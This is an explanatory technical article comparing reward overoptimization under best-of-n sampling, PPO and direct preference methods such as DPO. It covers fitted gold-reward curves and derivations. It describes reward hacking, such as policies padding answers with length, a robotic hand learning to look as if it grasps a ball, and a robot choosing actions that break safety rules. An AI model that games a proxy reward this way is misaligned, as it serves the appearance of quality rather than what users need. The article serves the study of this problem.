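# How reward overoptimization differs across best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient RL and direct preference methods

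## Three ways to optimize a language model for learned preferences

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers tune a language model too far toward a high score on a learned measure of human preference, which only approximates what people want. At first, responses with higher scores also tend to be better, but past some point the score keeps rising while quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

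Developers have three common ways to do this tuning. In best-of-n sampling, they draw several responses from the model and keep the one with the highest score. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), they use the score as a reward and train the model to increase it. Direct preference methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the model on stored comparisons without a separate scoring model. Experiments have found overoptimization with all three, though the curves do not all have the same shape.

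A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution a policy, π. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. The resulting model, before any optimization for preferences, is the reference policy, π_ref. Researchers use it as the baseline for measuring how far optimization moves the model. The formulas below are for a single prompt, and training averages them over many prompts.

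### From comparisons to a reward model

People find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks one (y_w) as preferred over the other (y_l).

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(y), a single number, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

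P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

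−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

A pair contributes 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets the zero point by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0.

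The fitted score is only a proxy for quality, and its errors can be large even on familiar material. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and it agreed with the raters on 71% of held-out pairs. Some of the remaining 29% probably reflects disagreement among the raters. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, but Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

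Optimization worsens the reward model's errors for two reasons, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data, and it may score poor ones highly. It may also have learned spurious correlations. Length is the standard example. If the longer answer was nearly always better in the training comparisons, the model can learn to reward length without limit. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

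### A gold reward model in place of people

To find where the proxy and quality diverge, a researcher has to measure quality at many levels of optimization and for many reward models. The differences are often small, so each measurement needs many human labels. Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive and replaced the human labelers with a second reward model, which they call the gold model.

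Their gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on instruction-following models. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and held out 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model, which was not used in the optimization. The gold reward stands in for true quality, so overoptimization begins when further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

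This design cheaply and exactly measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. It does not measure the gap between those labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. A rater can choose an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand trained on human feedback, which learned to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such judgments also gives high scores to answers that merely look right.

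The gold and proxy models in these experiments share the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may be correlated. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score will keep rising as the policy produces more of it. Quality as judged by people could therefore start to fall before the gold score does. The labels are also cleaner than human ones, since a gold model always ranks the same answers the same way.

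Work on direct preference methods often uses another substitute. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset and used the win rate to measure quality. Win rates and gold scores have different units and miss different aspects of quality, so the heights of their curves are not comparable.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The horizontal axis of these curves needs a measure of how much a method has changed the model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy:

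KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

E_π is the average over responses drawn from the optimized policy π. The quantity being averaged is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses and the reference policy gives each of them 50%. A policy that moves to 60% and 40% has a KL divergence of 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or 0.020 nats. Moving to 70% and 30% doubles the shift in probability but roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.082 nats. Because KL grows with the square of a small change, Gao and colleagues plot rewards against its square root, d, which behaves more like a distance. In this example, d roughly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29.

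KL measures every change in the distribution, useful or not, so a policy's d can grow from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward.

### Best-of-n and PPO as procedures

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, the system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The returned responses still follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Four samples give 0.64 nats and a thousand give 5.9, so the divergence grows slowly while the compute needed for each answer grows in proportion to n. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

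PPO changes the weights, through a loop that runs many times:

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. An update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. A second network, the value function, supplies the expectation.

A clipping rule limits how much each update can change the policy relative to its recent version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The responses in step 1 always come from the latest policy (called on-policy data), so as the policy changes, the reward model scores text that is less and less like the comparisons it was trained on.

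### The KL-penalized objective and its optimum

To keep the policy from wandering, developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. The objective is then to find the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers call it β, a letter that also serves for a coefficient of the fitted reward curves.) This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

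J(π) = −τ · E_π[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) ) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Let Z be the sum it does have, and define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Substituting this gives J(π) = −τ · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + τ log Z. The second term does not depend on π. The first is at most zero, and equals zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes J.

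This reweighting of the reference policy is called exponential tilting. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the odds of the optimal policy producing the higher-reward response rather than the other are 2.7 to 1 when τ = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 when τ = 0.1. The formula holds for any r, even one with errors, and a small τ magnifies those errors just as it magnifies real differences.

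PPO only approximates this optimum, since nobody can compute Z, a sum over every possible response. Not all experiments aim for this optimum, either. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. The optimum would then be a policy that always gives the single highest-scoring response, and they measured the path that training takes toward it.

### Training on the comparisons directly

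*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the tilting formula in reverse. The formula gives the optimal policy for each reward function, so a policy can also represent a reward function. This lets one fit the policy directly to the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

1. Solve the tilting formula for the reward: r(y) = τ log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + τ log Z.
2. Subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the term that nobody could compute cancels.
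3. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that y_w beats y_l becomes σ(τρ), where ρ = log( π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ).
4. Replace π_opt with the policy in training and minimize the average of −log σ(τρ) over the stored pairs.

The quantity τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) is the implicit reward, and it replaces the reward model's score in the earlier loss. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so ρ is 0 and the loss is log 2 for every pair. To give a winner a 73% chance of being preferred at τ = 0.1, the policy has to reach ρ = 10, which means shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000, as in the tilting example.

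Other losses can take the place of the logistic one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the whole family as the average of g(τρ) over the stored pairs, with g a convex function that slopes downward at zero. Three choices of g recur in the experiments. Two are Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), and the other is DPO. With z short for τρ:

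| Method | g(z) | Loss at z = 0 | Loss at z = 1 | Loss at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. SLiC's loss is flat once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's loss falls until that point and then rises.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) criticized DPO and proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can express that preference only through an infinite difference in reward. Exponential tilting then gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of τ, so the penalty no longer works. Small samples make this a practical problem, because a preference that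 80% of people hold can easily look unanimous after a handful of labels. In ordinary training, the reward model tends to underfit such data, which keeps the differences finite and the policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. IPO avoids the problem by maximizing the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, instead of an unbounded reward.

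The formulas in the table simplify the originals. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the IPO loss as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², so its target for ρ is 1/(2τ), half the target in the table's version for the same τ. The same penalty setting may therefore have different effects in different papers. The SLiC loss of Zhao and colleagues contains no reference policy. It compares the plain log-probabilities of winner and loser, and a separate term keeps the model near its starting point by training it on target summaries. They also tested a version that samples new responses and ranks them with a learned model, so SLiC does not always train on stored pairs alone.

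In theory, DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning end at the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state the conditions for DPO, which are that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and that the reward minimizes the reward-model loss. Tang and colleagues extend the correspondence to other direct preference methods, but they also show why it may not hold in training. The KL penalty is an average over responses that the current policy would produce. A direct method instead uses preference pairs collected beforehand, and its loss depends on the policy only through the probabilities of those stored responses, so the probabilities of all other responses are largely unconstrained. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained SLiC directly on stored human comparisons. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable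 length.

The methods thus differ in where their responses come from and in what supplies the learned signal.

| Method | What it samples | What it queries | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n responses per prompt from the reference policy | The reward model, on every sample | Which response the user receives; the weights stay fixed |
| PPO | New responses from the current policy in every round | The reward model, on every new response | The weights, after each round |
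| DPO, IPO and SLiC on stored pairs | Nothing new | The policy's own probabilities for the stored responses and, in the general loss, the reference policy's | The weights, to fit the stored comparisons |

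## Best-of-n sampling against a learned reward model

Best-of-n is the simplest of the three methods to study because a single number, n, controls how hard it optimizes. Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as n grows, and researchers have since studied when the resulting curve should hold.

### The 2022 experiment

The reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it for two passes over the example answers people wrote for InstructGPT, and drew the prompts from a broad range of written instructions. They trained each proxy on up to 90,000 gold-labeled comparisons. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters predicted the labels barely better than chance, and they left these out of the fits. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 in gold reward is one standard deviation.

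Plotting a curve requires the average gold reward at many values of n, and drawing new samples for each value would be wasteful. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that needs fewer samples, which OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. One draws a large pool of responses to a prompt, sorts them by proxy reward, and counts how often each would rank highest among all possible groups of n. For example, a pool of four responses contains six pairs, so with n = 2 the top response ranks highest in three pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. The estimate is then the average of the four gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same pool can be used for every n up to its own size.

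### How far n samples move the policy

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the ranks of the responses. Let u be a response's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One sample from the reference policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

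KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the winning sample. The result is 1.40 nats for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000, so the final sixtyfold increase in samples adds only 4.1 nats.

The derivation assumes that every response has a negligible probability, so that the same one is not sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n.

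They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two samples from the reference policy are identical. Long answers rarely repeat, so the formula is close for them. When a prompt has a one-word answer, repeats are common, and a plot based on the formula overstates the policy's distance from the reference.

### The fitted curve

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

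R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This is a parabola through the origin. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). The curve is back at zero when d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is where the maximum occurs.)

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples, and reaching zero again takes about 200 billion. The table adds a second curve with β doubled.

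| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With β = 0.2, drawing more than 40 times as many samples as the peak requires loses only 7% of the gain. Doubling β halves the height of the peak. It also moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to 12, because n grows exponentially with the square of d. At this higher β, drawing 1,000 samples would lose nearly all the improvement.

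Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after looking at data up to n = 1,000. The curve still fitted when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, so it predicted data they had not seen when they chose it. The extrapolation is shorter than the sample counts suggest, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2. The proxy reward was harder to fit, since a straight line in d did not match it well and their other fits underestimated it at larger d.

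The parabola also cannot hold for every n, because it falls without limit. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the response that the proxy ranks highest, so the gold reward levels off at that response's gold score.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

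| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, and best-of-10 sampling selects it. With more samples, the selected answers change to ones that the proxy scores higher. The gold reward falls, then recovers, and ends higher than it was for the sponge, so the gold model is also wrong in this case. In a forum summary of the paper, leogao wrote that this kind of mismatch between gold labels and human intent plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying what people want.

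### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and data held fixed, α and β both changed smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with β falling and both following roughly logarithmic trends. Developers could therefore fit the coefficients on small reward models and estimate in advance how far they could optimize against a larger one before true reward declined.

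More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed less regular trends than they did with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing, and selecting with them brought little gain. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Making four passes over the same data only reduced the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above the 2,000 threshold, larger reward models generally made better use of extra data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the range to 300,000 comparisons and finds that the peak gold gain grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

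Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's robustness to overoptimization depends only on its validation loss, so a small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on little would be equally robust if their losses matched. Their results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this.

Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from selection. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly equal. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

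### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart effects. Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random error, some responses win by luck, and the gold reward rises less than the proxy. Extremal Goodhart occurs outside the training distribution, where a relationship that the reward model learned from ordinary responses no longer holds.

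They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to noise, and most of β to failure on unfamiliar responses. The latter fits with β falling as reward models get larger and presumably more robust. They did not test this interpretation separately. A proxy that rewards length only because informative answers tend to be long would also produce a shortfall that looks like noise.

Best-of-n can return responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model, even though the reference policy generated both these responses and the training comparisons. This is because the comparisons contain few extreme responses. Of the 180,000 responses in the training pairs, about 180 would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompt, and only about three would rank in the top 1 in 60,000.

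A short calculation shows why Gao and colleagues needed something besides noise. Let the gold reward X be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy be X + Z, where Z is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance s². The average gold reward of responses with proxy reward p is then

E[X | X + Z = p] = p / (1 + s²)

Noise makes the slope of gold reward against proxy reward shallower, but the slope stays positive no matter how much noise there is. Raising n raises the proxy reward of the selected sample, so it must also raise the gold reward.

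How fast it rises depends on the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The average of this maximum is at most √(2 log n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. With s² = 1, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward. At n = 10, the average winner has a proxy reward of 2.2 and a gold reward of 1.1. These rise to 4.6 and 2.3 at n = 1,000, and to 6.0 and 3.0 at n = 60,000. Plotted against d, the gold reward is very nearly a straight line with a slope a little above 0.9. Normal noise alone would therefore give a positive α and a β of essentially zero.

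The paper's proof covers normally distributed noise and, approximately, noise confined to a narrow range. Since the measured gold reward does fall, either the noise is of another kind or something else causes the fall. The proof does not cover noise with rare, enormous values, and at large n most of the selected samples would be ones with such values.

Normal distributions can also produce a fall if the size of the error depends on the quality of the response. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, on problems whose answers are either right or wrong, picking the highest-scoring answer can reduce accuracy when the scores of wrong answers vary widely. For example, if half of a model's answers are right, and the scores of right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 while those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation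 2, then an answer that scores 1 is right 69% of the time. An answer that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time, because the wider spread of wrong answers' scores puts more of them at the extremes. Picking the better-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 59%, but with enough samples accuracy falls toward zero.

### Other shapes the curve can take

An inaccurate proxy does not always cause gold reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but best-of-n uses only the ranking, which is perfect. The result of best-of-n therefore depends on how gold reward varies with proxy percentile, especially near the top.

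*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the winning response's percentile, u, which has density n·u^(n−1). Raising n therefore shifts weight toward the top of the ranking. In the paper's toy example, the gold reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so it rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the 100th. The average gold reward of the selected responses rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.68 around n = 12, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

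They distinguish four shapes according to the slope of the gold reward at the two ends of the ranking.

| Gold reward as n grows | At the lowest proxy scores | At the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Rises with proxy | Rises with proxy |
| Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | Rises with proxy | Falls with proxy |
| Falls, then recovers ("reward grokking") | Falls with proxy | Rises with proxy |
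| Falls at once | Falls with proxy | Falls with proxy |

Because n starts at 1, a curve of the second type falls from the start if its calculated peak is below n = 1.

Their theorem goes further than this table, stating that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward. This is not true in general. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 55th and 65th percentiles by proxy and between the 99.85th and 99.95th, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward is 0.12 at n = 2, 0.02 at n = 10, 0.38 at n = 1,000 and 0.01 at n = 10,000, so it rises and falls twice. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves the narrower result that if the gold reward has a single peak across percentiles, its average has a single peak in n. That condition can fail when prompts differ. If the gold reward peaks at a low percentile for easy prompts and a high one for hard prompts, the average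 over both groups may have several turning points.

Khalaf and colleagues also looked for these shapes in trained reward models. Their reference policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. The proxies were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. In half the runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 stored responses each.

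In many runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, and this pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels and with fewer comparisons. In some runs the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was a single random sample. In others, with flipped labels and either 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, it fell or stayed flat at small and moderate n and then rose. Khalaf and colleagues did not explain this late rise, and with four random seeds per setting, how often it occurs is uncertain. Neither an immediate fall nor a late rise fits a parabola with positive α and β. Gao and colleagues worked with clean labels and mostly larger proxies, and their curve may depend on both. Khalaf and colleagues use their analysis to choose n, or a softer selection rule, from a sample of gold scores.

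### Best-of-n in robot control

Best-of-n can also select a robot's movements. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of motor commands. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such a model generate n sequences at each decision. A simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence over five time steps, and a scoring rule gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, then repeated the process.

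The proxy in this study is a simulator with deliberate errors, whereas the language experiments used a learned reward model. Khattar and colleagues either added random errors of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator, which served as the gold standard. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, with n from 1 to 75.

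Across all tasks and all three types of error, raising the number of candidates from n = 1 to n = 75 slightly increased the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without a safety violation, from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%. The errors had a larger effect on safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% when the simulator was accurate. Position errors were the most damaging and left safe completion at 44.5%, close to the n = 1 rate.

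Some tasks showed a clear reversal. In the hardest group of tasks near simulated human hands, with an over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. For handing over a soda can, position errors cut completion from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and a single task has only ten episodes at each n. When they increased the repetitions to 18, safe completion in the group near human hands still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the average proxy reward in that group also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so this is not a clean case of the proxy rising while quality drops.

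Khattar and colleagues' best evidence on mechanism is a count of how often the robot chose an action that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule in the accurate one. Between n = 5 and n = 75, such choices rose from 17 to 50 with an under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with an over-responsive one. For position errors, they reused the same saved decisions, allowed only candidates that looked safe, and found a rise from 95 to 161. Part of that increase may come from 268 hard decisions that they excluded at n = 5, because no candidate looked safe, but included at n = 75. A filter on predicted safety cannot remove these unsafe choices, because the faulty simulator predicted all of them to be safe.

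## PPO against the same reward models

Gao and colleagues also trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against the same proxies and scored it with the same gold model. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but it followed a different curve, and the policy moved much farther from the reference before the reward began to fall.

### The fitted curve

For PPO, they fitted the gold reward with

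R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β have their own values for PPO, separate from those for best-of-n.

The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At this distance, α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is β times the peak distance. The curve returns to zero when log d = α/β, at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Since KL is d squared, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

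The table shows two illustrative curves with α = 1.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 | −1.51 |

With β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL is 7.4 nats. Cutting β by a fifth raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats, because the distance at the peak grows exponentially with α/β. Larger reward models have a similar effect under PPO. Gao and colleagues found that they could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, so that only β fell as the proxy grew, whereas both coefficients changed for best-of-n.

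The shapes of the two curves are easier to compare when each is scaled to its own peak. If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for PPO, whatever the values of α and β.

| KL as a multiple of the peak's KL | Best-of-n, share of peak gold reward | PPO, share of peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
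| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Relative to its own peak, the PPO curve rises earlier and falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve. It is also flatter at the top, so overshooting the best distance by 20% loses about 2% of the gain with PPO, compared with 4% with best-of-n.

### Problems near the origin

The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 because −log d grows without limit as d shrinks. Gao and colleagues say in a footnote that the formula probably does not hold there. A bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows roughly where it has to fail. If gold rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with variance 1, no policy at distance d can gain more than √2 · d. For α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula exceeds this limit when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats, which is a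 tiny part of a PPO run.

Gao and colleagues also tried forms with a finite slope at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gave much worse extrapolation. Another form, d(α − βd^γ), becomes the best-of-n parabola when γ = 1. It fit best with small values of γ, for which d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the fitted curve is close to the logarithmic form with different coefficients. They kept the logarithm because it fits nearly as well with one fewer coefficient.

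The evidence for the PPO formula is weaker than the evidence for the parabola, which predicted best-of-n results that Gao and colleagues had not yet seen. They chose the PPO formula after seeing all the curves, then refitted its coefficients on the low-KL part of each run and checked how well it predicted the rest. This check tests the coefficients, but it isn't an independent test of the formula.

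The infinite slope also means that α can't be the slope at the origin in the PPO formula, as it is in the parabola. Instead, it is the gold reward at a KL of one nat, since log 1 = 0, and its value relative to β would change if KL were measured in bits. Gao and colleagues nevertheless interpret α for both methods as reflecting how much optimization goes into selecting noise. A commenter on leogao's forum post about the paper doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The reply was that some kinds of noise can be separated cleanly but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

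### Comparing the methods by KL

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same rise in gold reward and the same later fall. Best-of-60,000 is only 10 nats from the reference policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports PPO runs that went beyond 200 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10^87 samples per prompt to get that far.

Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its proxy ranking, so two responses with almost the same score keep almost the same relative odds. PPO can change those odds substantially because its updates reinforce whatever appeared in the responses that scored well, including incidental wording. We therefore can't conclude that PPO optimizes much harder, or that it is safer because it overoptimizes later.

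Suppose a model has two equally common ways to end an answer, and the proxy and gold reward models both score them equally. If training happens to shift the split from 50–50 to 99–1, the KL divergence grows by 0.64 nats. Ten independent shifts like this would add 6.4 nats, more than the total divergence of best-of-1,000 sampling, without changing either reward. Long responses contain many such choices. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

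KL also grows faster with effort in PPO than in best-of-n. With no KL penalty, PPO's KL increased roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d increased roughly in proportion to the steps. Doubling the length of such a run roughly quadruples its KL, while doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. One would expect the quadratic growth if each update moves the policy by a similar amount in a consistent direction, because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy.

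The number of steps is no better than KL as a common measure of optimization. After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, by an amount that depends on the implementation. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized.

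### Comparing the methods by proxy reward

The proxy reward is a more natural common axis, since both methods try to increase it. Plotted against it, the gold rewards of PPO and best-of-n look much more alike. But early on, PPO needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, so the gap between the two is wider. Later, PPO peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues do not explain either difference.

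An earlier experiment with human raters found a similar pattern. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers raised the average reward by increasing n in best-of-n and by weakening the KL penalty in PPO. At equal average reward, people judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy was farther from the starting model in KL. The paper does not give the data for this result, so it is unclear how close the match was or whether it extends past the peak.

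Part of the difference between the two fitted curves therefore comes from the choice of horizontal axis, but probably not all of it. If the proxy reward were exactly proportional to d for both methods, and the gold reward depended only on the proxy reward, stretching the axis would turn one curve into the other. But no stretching turns x(2 − x) into x(1 − log x). In the experiments, the proxy reward was only roughly linear in d, and the two methods matched only roughly when compared by proxy reward. These deviations could account for the different shapes.

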